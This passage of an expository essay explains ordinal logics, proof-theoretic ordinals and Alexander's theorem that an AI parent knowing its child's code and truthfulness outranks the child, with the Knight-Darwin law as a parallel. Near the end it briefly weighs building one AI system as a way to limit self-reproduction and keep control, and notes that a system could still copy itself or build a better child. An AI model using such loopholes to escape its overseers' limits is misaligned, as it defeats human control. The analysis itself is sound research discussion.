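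This proof depends entirely on the choice of loop. The infinitely many consistency statements below stage ω contribute nothing to it. To know that the altered loop is a notation for ω, we must know that it never finds a counterexample, and that is Fermat's Last Theorem itself. Turing recognized this and, in a passage Walsh quotes, called the result "of no value".

A lone parent gains nothing from it either. The parent could print a child of this type for any statement of the right form. If the statement is true, the child is sound and proves it, and if it is false, the child is inconsistent. The parent might as well have added the statement as an axiom. No single notation can settle every case, either. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that such a notation would give a consistent theory that proves every true statement of this form and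 whose axioms a program can list. That theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing hoped to reach all the truths of arithmetic, including more complicated ones such as "for every number there is a larger one with a certain property". For this he used a stronger step, which logicians call local reflection. For every arithmetical sentence *φ*, the child adds the axiom "if T proves *φ*, then *φ*". Con(T) is the case in which *φ* is 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T can prove one of these axioms only if it already proves *φ*, so the child gains many axioms that T cannot prove.

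Turing conjectured that for every true sentence of arithmetic, some notation would lead to a proof of it. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture for local reflection but proved it for a stronger step, uniform reflection. Local reflection gives the child a separate axiom for each sentence, while uniform reflection gives it general axioms, such as "for every whole number *x*, if T proves that *x* has this property, then *x* has it". If the child can show that T proves each case, it can then conclude that all numbers have the property. With local reflection it could accept any case you named but might never reach the general conclusion.

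Pakhomov and colleagues give a new and simpler proof of Feferman's theorem. From any arithmetical sentence *φ*, a program can construct an ordering of whole numbers that is well-founded if *φ* is true and has an infinite descending sequence if *φ* is false. We then repeat uniform reflection along this ordering, with one more step at the end. The resulting theory proves induction along the ordering, and *φ* follows. But the proof relies on our choice of ordering, and we can know that the ordering is well-founded only if we already know that *φ* is true.

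They also worked out how far the repetition has to go. For a true sentence that starts with "for every" and alternates between "for every" and "there is" in 2*n* + 1 blocks, a suitable ordering of length ω^*n* + 1 is always enough. Three blocks need at most ω+1, and five need at most ω²+1. The bound depends only on the sentence's grammatical form, not on how hard it is to prove. This also rules out ranking theorems by "depth", the smallest ordinal needed to prove them, as Turing had hoped to do. He had suspected this, and wrote that the idea "presupposes more than is justified".

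The ranking works better if we fix a natural system of notations in advance, so that nobody can encode an answer in the notations. Logicians have such systems for many ordinals and generally agree about which ones are natural. But Walsh stresses that no one has a precise definition of "natural", so there is no general rule we could program into a parent for choosing its next notation.

### Endless progress below a ceiling

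A better mechanical rule for choosing notations could get the lineage further, but every such rule has a limit. If the first parent is deterministic and takes no input, a program can simulate the whole lineage and list every axiom that any descendant adopts. If all the descendants are sound, and each keeps its parent's axioms, the combined theory is also sound, so it cannot prove its own consistency. No descendant can prove the combined theory's consistency either, because each works with only part of those axioms. So even a lineage that improves forever will never prove this true statement, which is determined by the first parent's code.

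Feferman showed that some unending paths through the notations lead to every truth of arithmetic. Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. A parent given such a path from outside would get more help than one given an oracle that answered every question in arithmetic.

The ceiling can also be very low. Walsh describes a result by Volodya Shavrukov and Albert Visser, who found a mechanical procedure that takes two sentences, one strictly stronger than the other over Peano arithmetic, and produces a third whose strength lies strictly between them. A parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic could keep the sentence Con(PA) in its code as a target, without using it as an axiom. Its child would adopt a sentence weaker than Con(PA) as an axiom, the grandchild would adopt one between that and Con(PA), and so on. Each generation would prove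 more than the last, endlessly, but none would ever prove Con(PA), which the simple recipe gives to the first child.

### The same lineage measured by ordinals

Proof theorists often measure theories by ordinals instead. The practice began with Gerhard Gentzen, who proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent if the ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero) is well-founded. This ordinal is the smallest one above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The rest of Gentzen's proof was elementary, so ε₀ seemed to measure what Peano arithmetic lacked.

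A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is usually defined by what the theory itself can prove. It is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the length of every ordering that a simple program can compute and that the theory proves to be well-founded. Defining it instead as the shortest ordinal along which induction proves the theory consistent doesn't work, because the result depends on how the ordinal is represented. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that, for any reasonable theory, induction along a sufficiently contrived presentation of ω is enough to prove consistency.

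By this measure, the child in the consistency-adding lineage is no better than its parent. Walsh states the general result, usually credited to Kreisel, that a theory's ordinal stays the same when we add any true sentence of the form "there is a set of whole numbers such that ...", where the rest is a statement of arithmetic. A true consistency statement can be put in this form by adding an unused "there is a set" at the front.

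Adding the axiom Con(T) may let the child prove some orderings well-founded that the parent cannot, but it never takes the child past the parent's ordinal. Suppose the child proves that some ordering L is well-founded. Then the parent can prove that either T is inconsistent or L is well-founded. Consider finite descents through L that may take their *k*th step only if no number up to *k* codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T. If T is inconsistent, this rule eventually stops every descent. If L is well-founded, every descent stops anyway. The parent can therefore prove that all these restricted descents end, and it can arrange them into an ordering that it proves well-founded. Since T is in fact consistent, the rule never stops a descent, so the new ordering is at least as long as L.

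This holds for theories that can express well-foundedness, which requires them to refer to sets of numbers as well as numbers. For example, ACA₀ extends Peano arithmetic with the sets that arithmetical formulas define. It proves the same statements about numbers as Peano arithmetic, and its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε₀. If the first parent reasons in ACA₀, its descendants prove ever more theorems, but their proof-theoretic ordinal remains ε₀. Alexander's ordinal intelligence also depends on which ordinals an agent can recognise, so it is closer to the proof-theoretic ordinal than to a count of theorems.

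Peano arithmetic cannot express well-foundedness, so the usual definition does not apply to it. The logician Lev Beklemishev introduced a finer ordinal that does. It counts how many times we can add a consistency statement to a weak theory of arithmetic, using a natural notation system for ordinals, before the result proves something the target theory cannot. For Peano arithmetic the count is ε₀, for its child, Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), it is ε₀ × 2, and for the grandchild it is ε₀ × 3. Each new axiom adds ε₀ because the theory can apply all the reasoning of Peano arithmetic to that axiom, which yields another ε₀ rounds of consistency statements.

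## The theorem that a lone parent outranks its child

A parent that adds a consistency statement to its own axioms knows its child's code, but it cannot know that the child is sound. In two papers, from 2019 and 2020, Alexander proved that a parent that knows both always has a higher ordinal intelligence than its child. This measure ranks agents by the ordinals they can recognise, so the theorem needs an exact definition of the programs that name ordinals.

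### Programs that name ordinals

Alexander wanted a simple mathematical object that captures an agent's ability to write agents that can write agents, and so on without end. "A program that prints programs" captures only the ability to write programs, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" captures only the ability to write program-writers. Every longer phrase of this kind also stops after finitely many levels, so Alexander used a definition that refers to itself: an ordinal notation is a program whose outputs are all ordinal notations.

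To keep the definition from being circular, Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits it. We can build this set from the bottom up. "End" is a notation because it prints nothing, so it has no output that could break the rule. Print('End') is a notation because it prints only "End". A program that prints its own text is not a notation, because it could enter the set only if it were already there.

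As before, each notation names the smallest ordinal above all those that its outputs name, so "End" names 0 and Print('End') names 1. This is the loop that prints the whole series and so names ω:

```
X = "End"
repeat forever:
    print X
    X = "Print('" + X + "')"
```

We can name larger ordinals by changing the first line. If X starts as the text of this loop, the new program prints notations for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so it names ω·2. If X starts as the text of that program, the result names ω·3. Rather than continue by hand, we can write a program that makes the substitutions itself. It prints the first loop, pastes that loop's text into the first line of a second one, prints the second, and repeats. Its outputs name ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, so it names ω². Alexander leaves ω³, ω^ω and ε₀ as exercises, then invites the reader to think of ways to get far beyond ε₀.

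It can be hard to tell whether a program is a notation. For example, Turing's altered loop is a notation only because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If the theorem had a counterexample, the loop and a program that prints it would each be an output of the other, so neither could enter the set of notations.

### An agent's level

Let |*p*| be the ordinal that a notation *p* names. The ordinal intelligence of a truthful agent X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal greater than |*p*| for every *p* that X knows to be a notation. We can call this the agent's level.

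An agent that recognises only "End" and Print('End') is at level 2, the smallest ordinal above 0 and 1. An agent that recognises a notation for every finite number, but none for ω or anything larger, is at level ω. A notation counts only if the agent knows it is one. A program that prints every possible string eventually prints every notation, but these don't count because the program doesn't distinguish them from the other strings.

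No truthful agent can recognise every notation. The proof starts from the fact that no program can print all the notations and nothing else. All of such a program's outputs would be notations, so it would be a notation itself and would have to appear among its own outputs. The ordinal it names would then be greater than itself, which is impossible. But some program can list everything an agent of Alexander's kind knows, and a small change makes it print only the programs the agent knows to be notations. If the agent is truthful, these are all notations, so the list must leave out some notations.

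We can even identify a notation that X misses. Let P be a program that prints exactly the notations X recognises. P is itself a notation, and it names the smallest ordinal above all of theirs, which is |X|. X cannot recognise P as a notation, because |X| would then have to be greater than itself. So every agent's level has a notation that the agent cannot recognise, though another agent might.

### Does the measure capture intelligence?

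Alexander argues that naming large ordinals requires pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. Going from ω to ω+1 and ω+2 requires only repetition. Reaching ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and replacing the repetition with a loop, and reaching ω² requires a loop that writes loops. Any agent with a given set of facts and techniques can reach everything that applying them repeatedly can produce, but it needs a new idea to go further. Alexander conjectures that each such jump requires strictly more intelligence than the one before, but this conjecture is informal and unproven.

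His second argument compares measures of intelligence to ladders. A ladder cannot show which agent is the best climber if many agents can reach the top rung. A ladder without a top can have the same fault. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure whose rungs are whole numbers, and Alexander points out that many agents can climb as high on it as they like. IQ tests also fail to rank machines, because for any given test someone can write an otherwise unintelligent program that does superbly on it. On the ladder of ordinal notations, however, every truthful agent has a rung it cannot reach.

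Ordinals also allow a possibility that whole numbers rule out. A master agent might design assistants forever, each much more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. If intelligence were a whole number, the assistants' scores would rise by at least one each time and eventually pass the master's. Alexander sees no reason why real intelligence must work this way, since the conclusion follows only from how whole numbers are ordered. With ordinals, a master at level ω² could build assistants at levels ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on without any of them ever reaching its own level.

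The argument about new ideas is convincing for an agent that finds its notations unaided, but an agent can also learn them from someone else. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that its mathematics professor, whom it trusts, said that ε₀ is an ordinal. The agent concludes that a standard program for ε₀ is a notation, which puts the agent above level ε₀ although it has invented nothing. A programmer could get the same result by giving the agent one more axiom. A high level therefore shows that the agent or someone else had the necessary ideas.

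The measure also puts all agents in a single order, although one agent may be better than another at some things and worse at others. Alexander accepts this and compares his measure to IQ, which psychologists use despite the same problem. A higher-ranked agent can lack facts that a lower-ranked agent knows. An agent can also be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals.

A more basic objection is that an intelligent agent is more than a set of known facts. Alexander takes this objection from *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2007 paper in which Wang replied to philosophers who used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines could never match the human mind. Gödel's theorem concerns axiomatic systems, which start from fixed axioms, apply fixed rules that preserve truth, and never contradict themselves. Wang argues that an intelligent system is open, meaning that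 it keeps acquiring knowledge from its environment, draws plausible conclusions that new information may overturn, and may hold contradictory beliefs.

Alexander agrees that an agent is much more than its mathematical knowledge, but considers that knowledge an important part of its intelligence. An agent with broad abilities should be able to attempt any reasonable, clearly defined task, and naming large ordinals is such a task. He adds that "intelligence" is only a label, and the theorem would be just as true if the measure were called "mathematical-knowledge-level".

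Alexander's method of having an agent list what it knows in an empty room also works for an open agent. If we cut off the agent's senses at a chosen moment and have it start listing, the facts it would go on to state form a fixed set, which determines its level at that moment. The same agent might have a different level after another day of observing the world. Alexander admits that some agents would misbehave, for example by falling silent or by asserting that 1 = 0 out of spite, and he says little about them.

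The reply about labels leaves the mathematics intact but weakens what we can conclude from it. If |X| measures only mathematical knowledge, a child with a lower level than its parent might still be the better doctor, engineer or chess player. Wang's point also limits the theorem's range, because the theorem applies only to truthful agents, and a system that holds some false beliefs is not one.

### Total endorsement

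Alexander's term for what the parent must know about its child is total endorsement. Agent X totally endorses agent Y if X knows two things:

- **Y's truthfulness.** For every statement *φ*, X knows that if Y knows *φ*, then *φ* is true.
- **Y's code.** For every property that the agents' shared language can express, there is a program that X knows to list exactly the things that Y knows to have the property.

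In symbols, with K_X and K_Y for what the two agents know, the first condition is

K_X(K_Y *φ* → *φ*) for every *φ*.

The second is that for every formula *φ*(*x*) there is a program *n* such that

K_X(for all *x*: K_Y *φ*(*x*) ↔ *n* prints *x*).

The second condition is slightly weaker than requiring X to have Y's complete source code, because X may use a different program for each property. An agent that has the source code can produce all these programs with small edits.

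An agent can satisfy either condition without the other. The parent in the consistency-adding lineage knows its child's code but doesn't know whether the child is truthful. Conversely, someone can trust everything a great mathematician has proved or will prove without knowing how the mathematician thinks.

Alexander's theorem concerns truthful agents that have deductive closure and whose knowledge some program can list. They must also know one rule about notations, that a program is a notation if all its outputs are. Alexander calls this rudimentary knowledge of ordinals, and the agents need not know anything else about the subject. Under these conditions:

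**If X totally endorses Y, then |X| > |Y|.**

Alexander applies the theorem, which does not mention parents or children, to self-reproduction by arguing that a lone parent will normally endorse its child. A parent that designed the child without help presumably knows the child's code. If it wanted the child to be highly intelligent, it would have designed the child not to believe mathematical falsehoods. Alexander sees the same idea in Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Both steps can be challenged, and the first fails if two parents each write half of the child's code and keep their halves secret.

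### The proof

X first writes a program P that prints every notation Y would name. To do this, X writes a general program that takes any agent's code and prints all the programs that agent would identify as notations if ordered to list notations forever. X then pastes Y's code into the general program. This only requires editing text, so X never has to run P or Y.

The rest of the proof goes as follows:

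1. X knows that P prints exactly the programs that Y knows to be notations. This is part of knowing Y's code.
2. X knows that every program that Y knows to be a notation really is one. This is part of knowing Y's truthfulness.
3. X knows that everything P prints is a notation. This follows from lines 1 and 2, and X has deductive closure.
4. X knows that if everything P prints is a notation, then P is a notation. This is the one rule about notations that X must know.
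5. X knows that P is a notation, from lines 3 and 4.
6. Therefore |X| > |P|, because X's level is above the ordinal of every notation that X recognises.
7. X is truthful, so what it knows in line 1 is true, and P does print exactly the programs that Y knows to be notations. P therefore names the smallest ordinal above all of theirs, which by definition is Y's level. So |P| = |Y|.
8. Therefore |X| > |Y|.

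Suppose Y recognises a notation for every finite number and nothing larger, so its level is ω. P prints all those notations, so P names ω. X knows that P is a notation, so X's level is at least ω+1.

Y might also be able to write P, if it has its own code. But it could not complete the argument, because line 2 would then require Y to know that it is right about notations, and by Reinhardt's result, no agent of this kind can totally endorse itself. The parent outranks the child because it can know that the child is right about notations, while the child cannot know this about itself.

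For most parents the gap is much larger than one step. If X understands the simplest programs, it knows that a program that prints only P is a notation, because P is a notation. The same is true of a program that prints only that program, and so on. These programs name |Y|+n for every positive integer n, so X's level is at least |Y| + ω.

Unlike Gödel's proof, this one uses no self-referential statement. The formal language in Alexander's 2019 paper lacks the symbols for addition and multiplication that Gödel's method needs. X does not have to know that it is itself truthful, so the theorem could cover parents that doubt their own reliability. The converse of the theorem is false, because one agent can have a higher level than another without knowing the other's code and truthfulness.

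A parent cannot escape the theorem by choosing the child at random from a list. Suppose X knows that the child will be truthful and will be one of *k* candidates, but not which one. Alexander points out that X must then know that every candidate is truthful, since otherwise it could not rule out an untruthful child. By the theorem, every candidate is below X's level, including the one chosen.

### No infinite chain of endorsement

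Suppose that there were an infinite chain of agents X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each totally endorsed the next. By the theorem, their levels would satisfy

|X₁| > |X₂| > |X₃| > ...

without end, which is impossible because ordinals are well-founded. There is therefore no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next.

This conclusion is about which agents know the code and truthfulness of which others. It does not mention ordinals or intelligence, so it holds even if ordinal intelligence has nothing to do with intelligence. Programmers use the same method when they prove that a program halts by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever, whether or not the quantity is interesting in itself.

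The result also rules out circles of endorsement. If two agents totally endorsed each other, alternating between them would give an infinite chain. The same argument covers an agent that totally endorses itself, so Reinhardt's result follows for agents that know the rule about notations. The language must be able to express that a program is a notation, because logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories in some weaker languages.

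Suppose the first agent in a lineage is at level ω and each parent totally endorses its child. The first child's level must then be a finite number, and that number is the most generations that can follow it. If the child is at level 1,000, for example, at most 1,000 generations can come after it. The first child could be at any finite level, so the lineage has no maximum length until that child exists.

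This example uses only the fact that levels fall, and it requires agents that know very little. An agent that understands the simplest programs recognises "End", Print('End') and all the later programs in the series, so its level is at least ω. A parent that totally endorses such a child must be at level ω·2 or above. For these agents, we can start the lineage at ω². The first child could be at level ω·1000, and each later generation must go down by at least one multiple of ω, so there can be at most 999 generations after the child. Again, the first agent's level does not determine the number 1,000.

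The theorem therefore rules out an endless lineage but not a very long one. It allows a first agent at level ω² to have a trillion generations of endorsed descendants. But no endorsed child, even in the first generation, can have a higher level than its parent.

Endorsed descendants can improve in other ways. A child may solve more practical problems than its parent, and it may run so much faster that the parent could never simulate it. Alexander compares this to the hydra game, which the mathematicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris described in 1982. A player cuts heads off a branching monster, which usually grows new ones and may become far larger than it began. Yet the hydra always dies if the player keeps cutting, because each possible hydra corresponds to an ordinal, and every cut lowers that ordinal. In the same way, a lineage might get faster and more useful for many generations while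 its level keeps falling.

### The Knight-Darwin Law

Alexander noticed that this result resembles the Knight-Darwin Law in biology. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin proposed that no organism fertilises itself forever, and that every line needs a cross with another individual, perhaps at very long intervals. He credited the horticulturalist Andrew Knight with an earlier version of the idea. The law's name appears in an 1898 article by Darwin's son Francis.

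Darwin's evidence included his own experiments and the experience of breeders, who found that crosses between varieties or strains gave vigorous and fertile offspring, while close inbreeding reduced vigour and fertility. He thought the law also explained why so many flowers leave their pollen-bearing parts exposed to the rain, even though rain harms fertilisation, because an open flower can receive pollen from another plant. Darwin Online's comparison of the book's six editions shows that he wrote "an eternity of generations" until 1866 and changed this to "a perpetuity" in 1869. Until 1866 he also admitted that people were "utterly ignorant" of the law's meaning.

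Alexander (2012) took the words about eternity literally in *Infinite graphs in systematic biology, with an application to the species problem*. In a diagram of all the organisms that have ever lived or will ever live, with an arrow from each parent to each of its children, the Knight-Darwin Law means that no infinite path consists entirely of organisms with fewer than two parents. If life eventually ends, there are no infinite paths and the law is trivially true, even if every organism reproduces alone. Alexander therefore reads Darwin as assuming, at least for simplicity, that life might continue forever. He compares this to physicists treating a crystal as infinite to study its symmetry.

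No observation of finite length could refute the law in this form, but biologists can ask whether lines that seem solitary occasionally cross. Colonies of the clonal raider ant have no queens, and their workers produce nearly identical daughters without mating. Researchers had kept large numbers of these ants for more than 17 years without seeing any sign of sex. Lacy, Châline and Kronauer (2026), in *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant*, sequenced the genome of an ant from a colony found in Taiwan in 2001. Its nuclear DNA was a roughly even mixture of two known clonal lines, A and B. Its mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from the mother, differed from line A's at one position and from line B's at 271.

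The ant's line must therefore descend from a line A mother and a line B father. Lacy and colleagues estimate from typical mutation rates that the two mated between the 1620s and the late 1990s. They do not know how, because the workers lack the organ in which other female ants store sperm, and nobody has described a queen of this species. Other biologists have found signs of rare sex in brine shrimp, stick insects and microscopic animals called bdelloid rotifers, all of which include species that seemed entirely asexual.

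Some orchids provide evidence closer to what Darwin had in mind. Two Japanese species of the genus *Gastrodia* produce only closed flowers that pollinate themselves, so they seem to have no way of crossing with other plants. Suetsugu, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signature and evolutionary history of completely cleistogamous lineages*, compared their DNA with that of their nearest relatives, which have open flowers, and concluded that both species lost their open flowers very recently, possibly within the last 1,000 to 2,000 years. Plants with only closed flowers are also extremely rare, so the team suspects that such species do not last long. This fits Darwin's law but does not establish it, because two young species cannot show what happened to older ones.

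The law may also have exceptions. Alexander (2026), in *Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points*, acknowledges evidence that some species are purely asexual. The most extreme cases are certain bdelloid rotifers, and even there the evidence is disputed. A recent study suggests that one such rotifer, *Adineta vaga*, may exchange genes, though the data don't yet show whether individuals do so through sexual reproduction or by other means. Alexander notes that the animal would have more than one parent in either case if we count non-sexual gene transfer as a kind of parenthood.

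Alexander's version for machines replaces organisms with truthful agents. There is no infinite sequence of truthful agents in which each creates the next, knows the next agent's code, and knows that the next agent is truthful. So if a lone parent always knows its child's code, and every parent in an infinite line knows that its child is truthful, then some of the children must have more than one parent.

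Darwin's law is a generalisation from experience that may have exceptions, while Alexander's is proved from its assumptions. Biologists think that asexual lines die out because they accumulate harmful mutations and adapt too slowly to new conditions. An asexual daughter can be as fit as her mother, and the damage may take thousands of generations to matter. In Alexander's lineage, by contrast, the level falls in every generation, even without any mistakes, because the parent knows the child so well. A second biological parent helps by contributing different genes, but a second designer makes a difference in Alexander's theory only if it keeps part of the child's code secret from the first.

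## What the theorem assumes and how a child could still exceed its parent

Alexander's theorem ranks a parent above its child only if the parent knows the child's code and knows that the child is truthful. The agents must also deduce the consequences of what they know, and the comparison treats them as isolated from the outside world. If any of these conditions fails, the child may rank higher. When the parent doesn't know that the child is truthful, it can use a simple method to build a child that outranks it.

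### A better child that the parent cannot vouch for

A parent at level ω recognises "End", Print('End') and every later program in that series as a notation, and it knows the rule that a program is a notation if all its outputs are. The loop that prints the whole series is therefore a notation, but this parent doesn't know that. It knows that the first output is a notation, that the second is, and so on, but it can't deduce the general statement that all of them are, because a deduction can use only finitely many facts. Mathematical induction would let it prove the general statement, but this parent lacks induction.

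The parent now writes a child that knows everything the parent knows, and adds one statement that it has not proved: "the loop is a notation". The statement is true, so the child is as truthful as its parent. The child recognises a notation for ω, which gives

|child| ≥ ω+1 > ω = |parent|.

The parent has the child's complete code, and it can write a program P that prints every notation the child recognises. One of those notations is the loop, but the parent doesn't know that the loop is a notation. It therefore cannot conclude that P is a notation, and the proof of the theorem cannot continue. The theorem rules out only certified improvement, in which the parent knows that its better child is truthful, so a parent could still build a better child without knowing that the child is truthful.

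A truthful parent can exceed its own level in its child without a lucky guess like this one. Every truthful parent X fails to recognise one particular notation for its own level, the program P that prints exactly the notations X does recognise. X can write P by obtaining its own text and adding a filter. It then gives the child everything it knows, plus the statement "P is a notation". This statement is true because X is truthful, and it puts the child at level |X|+1 or higher. The child is also truthful, so it can do the same for its own child, and the level rises in every generation.

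The recipe resembles the one that adds consistency statements, except that it raises the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. Kreisel showed that adding a true sentence of the form "there is a set such that ..." leaves the ordinal unchanged, and this result covers true consistency statements. It doesn't cover the claim that P is a notation, which means that P belongs to every set of programs that obeys the rule for notations, and so has the form "for every set ...".

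As in the consistency-adding lineage, the descendants' levels have a ceiling if the first parent is deterministic and takes no input. A single program can then list every notation that any descendant recognises. That program is itself a notation for an ordinal, and no descendant's level is higher than that ordinal.

Alexander's axioms require an agent to know the truths of logic, to know what follows from its other knowledge, and to be right. They don't require it to have a reason for what it believes, so the child can know that the loop is a notation even though nobody has given it a reason. Many philosophers would object that a true belief needs some justification to count as knowledge. But that stricter definition would also deny knowledge to any machine that merely received its axioms from a programmer, which would leave very few machines for the theorem to rank.

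Alexander expects a parent to know that its child is truthful because it would have designed the child that way. But a parent can aim for truthfulness without knowing that it has succeeded, just as someone can design a sound bridge without being able to prove that it will stand.

The parent doesn't need to know that the child is truthful about everything, though. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, proved a version of the theorem in which the parent need only know which programs the child takes to be notations, and that the child is right about those. A parent could distrust everything its child believes about medicine and still outrank it. Doubt stops the theorem from applying only if the parent doubts the child's judgement about notations.

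The same paper describes families of truthful agents in which every agent knows the exact code of every other, but knows the truthfulness only of those below it in some order, which must be well-founded. The construction also works if the agents know the rule about notations. Each agent then outranks all those below it, even though they have its complete code, so knowing a program's code is not enough to outrank it.

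Certainty can also be hard to reach. Lu tested this in a much simpler setting, where a learner asks a teacher about a hidden rule and must decide when to dismiss the teacher. Under a statistical method, the learner dismissed the teacher once a test on fresh examples indicated an error rate of at most 2%. Under a stricter method, it waited until the answers had settled the rule for every possible input. When 99% of the examples came from a narrow set of similar cases, the learner using the statistical method dismissed the teacher in about 91% of 600 trials, and its average error rate was then about 0.3%. With the strict method, it dismissed the teacher in only about 5%, because the examples needed to settle the rule rarely turned up. When the learner was given a list of the right questions to ask, it reached certainty every time.

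Alexander's theorem does not cover a parent that, like the statistical method, accepts a small risk of error. A parent that is 99.9% sure its child is truthful may well have built a better child. It cannot remove the remaining risk with an automatic check that always gives the right answer, because *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

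### Printing a copy

The simplest objection to the theorem is that an agent could print a copy of itself. The copy would have the same level as the original, but the theorem seems to require a child's level to be lower than its parent's. Alexander replies that the agent can print the copy but cannot then know that the copy is truthful. If it knew that, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt proved impossible for an idealised truthful agent.

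A truthful agent that can reason about programs cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful. To see why, let E be a program that runs the agent's code, reads the resulting list of everything the agent knows, and halts if it finds the statement "E runs forever". If that statement were on the list, E would halt and the statement would be false. A truthful agent lists no false statements, so the statement never appears, and E does run forever. If the agent knew its own code, it would know what E does. If it also knew that it was truthful, it could follow this argument and conclude that E runs forever. That would put the statement on its list, which is a contradiction.

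An agent can have either half of this self-knowledge without the other. Reinhardt conjectured, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) contains a more general result, that a truthful agent can learn that it is truthful and remain so, provided that its other knowledge meets a technical condition. If such an agent knows the rule about notations, it can work out that some program is a notation for its own level, but not which program.

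Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, built the opposite case, a truthful machine that knows its own code precisely but does not know that it is truthful. For each number *n*, he wrote a set of axioms that includes, for every statement, the claim that the machine knows the statement exactly when program *n* lists it. These claims are false for most values of *n*, but by the recursion theorem there is a value for which program *n* lists exactly what follows from the axioms that mention *n*.

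If this kind of machine also knows the rule about notations, it could follow the recipe for a better child, knowing that P prints exactly the notations the machine recognises. It would lack only the assurance that it is right about all of them.

Alexander's reply therefore saves the theorem, but he concedes that a lone parent can produce an endless line of copies, all at the same level. He writes elsewhere that without outside help the descendants' knowledge "must degenerate", but this is true only of descendants whose parents know them to be truthful. Copies don't degenerate, and descendants can even improve if each generation adds "P is a notation".

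### Two parents with a secret

Alexander emphasises the loophole that a parent may not know its child's code. Suppose two parents each write half of a child's code and keep that half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can know that the child is truthful, but neither knows its full code. The theorem then doesn't apply to either parent, and the child may outrank both.

For example, suppose both parents recognise every finite notation and nothing larger. One knows that if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, then Turing's altered loop is a notation. The other knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Each secretly writes what it knows into the child. Neither parent recognises the loop as a notation, but the child does because it knows both facts. The child's level is therefore at least ω+1, while each parent's level is ω.

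If the parents now tell each other everything, both can recognise the loop. Both also know the child's full code, and they already knew the child was truthful, so by the theorem both now outrank it. The child's ability has not changed. The secret had only kept the parents from learning something that would have raised their own levels.

The child benefited because its parents knew different things. If they had started with the same knowledge and put only that into the child, it would have known nothing new, however well they kept the secret. Even with different knowledge, two parents that trust their child can never give it a higher level than they could have reached by pooling what they know. To see why, imagine a third agent that knows everything either parent knows and everything that follows from it. This agent knows both halves of the code and knows that the child is truthful, so by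 the theorem, its level is higher than the child's.

Alexander gives a different limit for the case where one agent created both parents by itself. If this ancestor can infer the child's code and truthfulness from what it knows about the parents, then the child's level is below the ancestor's. For the child's level to exceed those of both its parents and the ancestor, the parents must have got something from elsewhere, such as different experiences of the world. He leaves open how far the first AI systems that humans create would limit the intelligence of later ones.

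Alexander also speculates that, if collaboration is essential, researchers who want robust AI might build many different systems that can produce offspring together. People who worry about losing control might build only one, since the theorem would then limit its ability to reproduce. The second suggestion is not safe to rely on, because a single system could still copy itself or build a better child whose truthfulness it could not prove.

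A lone parent that is deterministic and knows the procedure it is following cannot use the loophole by dividing itself into two sealed halves that each write part of the child. "Carry out this procedure, then run the program it produces" is itself a program that lists what the child knows, and the theorem requires no better knowledge of the child's code than that. If the parent's knowledge is also deductively closed, the parent knows the exact text the procedure produces, because the finite calculation that produces the text also proves what it is.

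Such a parent can fail to know the child's code only if it does not know the procedure. This is possible if the procedure uses the parent's own code and the parent, like Carlson's machine, does not know which code is its own. But even then, the parent could read the finished child's code, and would be unsure only whether that code is truthful.

A parent can know its child's code, in the sense the theorem requires, without understanding it. For example, the parent could copy a billion learned numbers into the child with no idea what any of them does. The premise can therefore still hold for modern AI systems that are hard to interpret, although this difficulty makes it much harder to know that a child is truthful.

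Alexander's reply about random choice also applies only to a parent that knows every candidate is truthful. A parent that accepts some bad candidates could still produce a truthful child that outranks it. Suppose the parent has ten programs that might be notations, and seven of them are, all naming ordinals above its level. If the parent picks a program at random and adds to the child the claim that this program is a notation, there is a 70% chance that the child is truthful and outranks the parent. There is a 30% chance that the child has a false belief, and the parent cannot tell which has happened.

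### Missing a consequence, or lacking the words

Deductive closure seems to be the least realistic of the premises. Alexander mentions that a real agent might state A, and state that A implies B, but never state B because its memory is limited. Without closure, a parent could know its child's code and know that the child is truthful, but never infer what follows from the two facts together. Its list would then lack the notation P, and the child might have the higher level.

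This does little to avoid the theorem's conclusion, however, because the proof uses closure for only a few short steps, which a parent with modest reasoning ability could complete in finite time. The lack of closure matters far more for practical abilities such as chess.

The agents' language must also be able to express that a program is a notation, and Alexander proved that the theorem fails without this condition. If the language can express only arithmetic and what the agents know, some families of truthful agents contain an endless chain in which each agent knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful.

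The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such families existed only for well-founded orders. Then, among orders that a program can list, "well-founded" could be defined as having a family of truthful agents that fits the order. This definition uses only arithmetic and arithmetical truth, and logicians already knew that no definition in those terms can capture well-foundedness. So at least one order that is not well-founded must also have such a family.

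Because the argument is indirect, it gives no example. It also doesn't show whether a program could follow the chain from one agent to the next, which must be possible if each agent actually builds its successor. Alexander's answer to such chains is that an artificial general intelligence would understand the richer language. That is reasonable, since a few lines of text can explain a notation. But it means that the impossibility of an endless chain depends on the agents' vocabulary as well as on what they know about each other.

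### Children that keep learning

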